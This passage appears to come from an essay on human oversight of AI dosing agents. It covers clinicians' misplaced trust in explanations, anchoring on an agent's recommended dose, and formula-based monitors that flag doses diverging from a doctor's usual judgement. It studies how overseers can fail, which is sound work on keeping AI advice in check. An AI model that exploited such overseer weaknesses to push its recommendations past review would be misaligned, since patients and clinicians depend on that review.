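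This design addresses a gap in the Imperial College simulation, which showed the same explanations with safe and unsafe doses. Clinicians who read a nonsensical explanation should become less confident, unless they are merely reassured by its presence. But the researchers corrupted only the explanation, not the dose, so the design tests misplaced trust in explanations. Their score also combined the dose's accuracy with the clinician's confidence, which an overseer would want to see separately.

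### Forming an opinion before seeing the advice

A doctor who sees a recommended dose first may find it hard to think of a very different one. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000, before both groups estimate the price. Their estimates can be expected to differ by about $35,000, half the difference between the two numbers. The first number affects which cars come to mind, and people confidently deny that it influenced them.

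Writing down a dose before seeing the agent's should weaken this effect. The Imperial College physicians did this and then moved their doses only about a fifth of the way towards the advice. This doesn't prove that the order helped, because no group saw the advice first, and prescribing for a patient is very different from guessing car prices. A trial could test this by randomly assigning doctors to one order or the other and including some bad recommendations.

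A prior opinion also gives the expert something to investigate. Morse warns that players who look at KataGo's answer first never form a question of their own. A doctor who expected a low dose and sees a high one can ask why, but without that expectation may not notice anything to question.

Asking doctors for an independent opinion before every recommendation would take much of the time that an agent is supposed to save. An alternative is to collect a doctor's opinions in advance and fit a simple formula to them. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed psychiatric patients from personality tests. Formulas that imitated each clinician were almost always more accurate than the clinician, because they applied the same judgement consistently. Inconsistency is a weakness of human overseers, as the air traffic controllers showed when they rejected their own earlier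 solutions.

A similar formula could compare each dose an agent recommends with what a particular doctor would normally prescribe, and alert her when they differ widely. Fatigue and the agent's advice wouldn't affect it. But this use extends a result about diagnosis to a different task, and the formula would reproduce the doctor's blind spots along with her skill, just as one based on the judgement of Go professionals would have flagged move 37.
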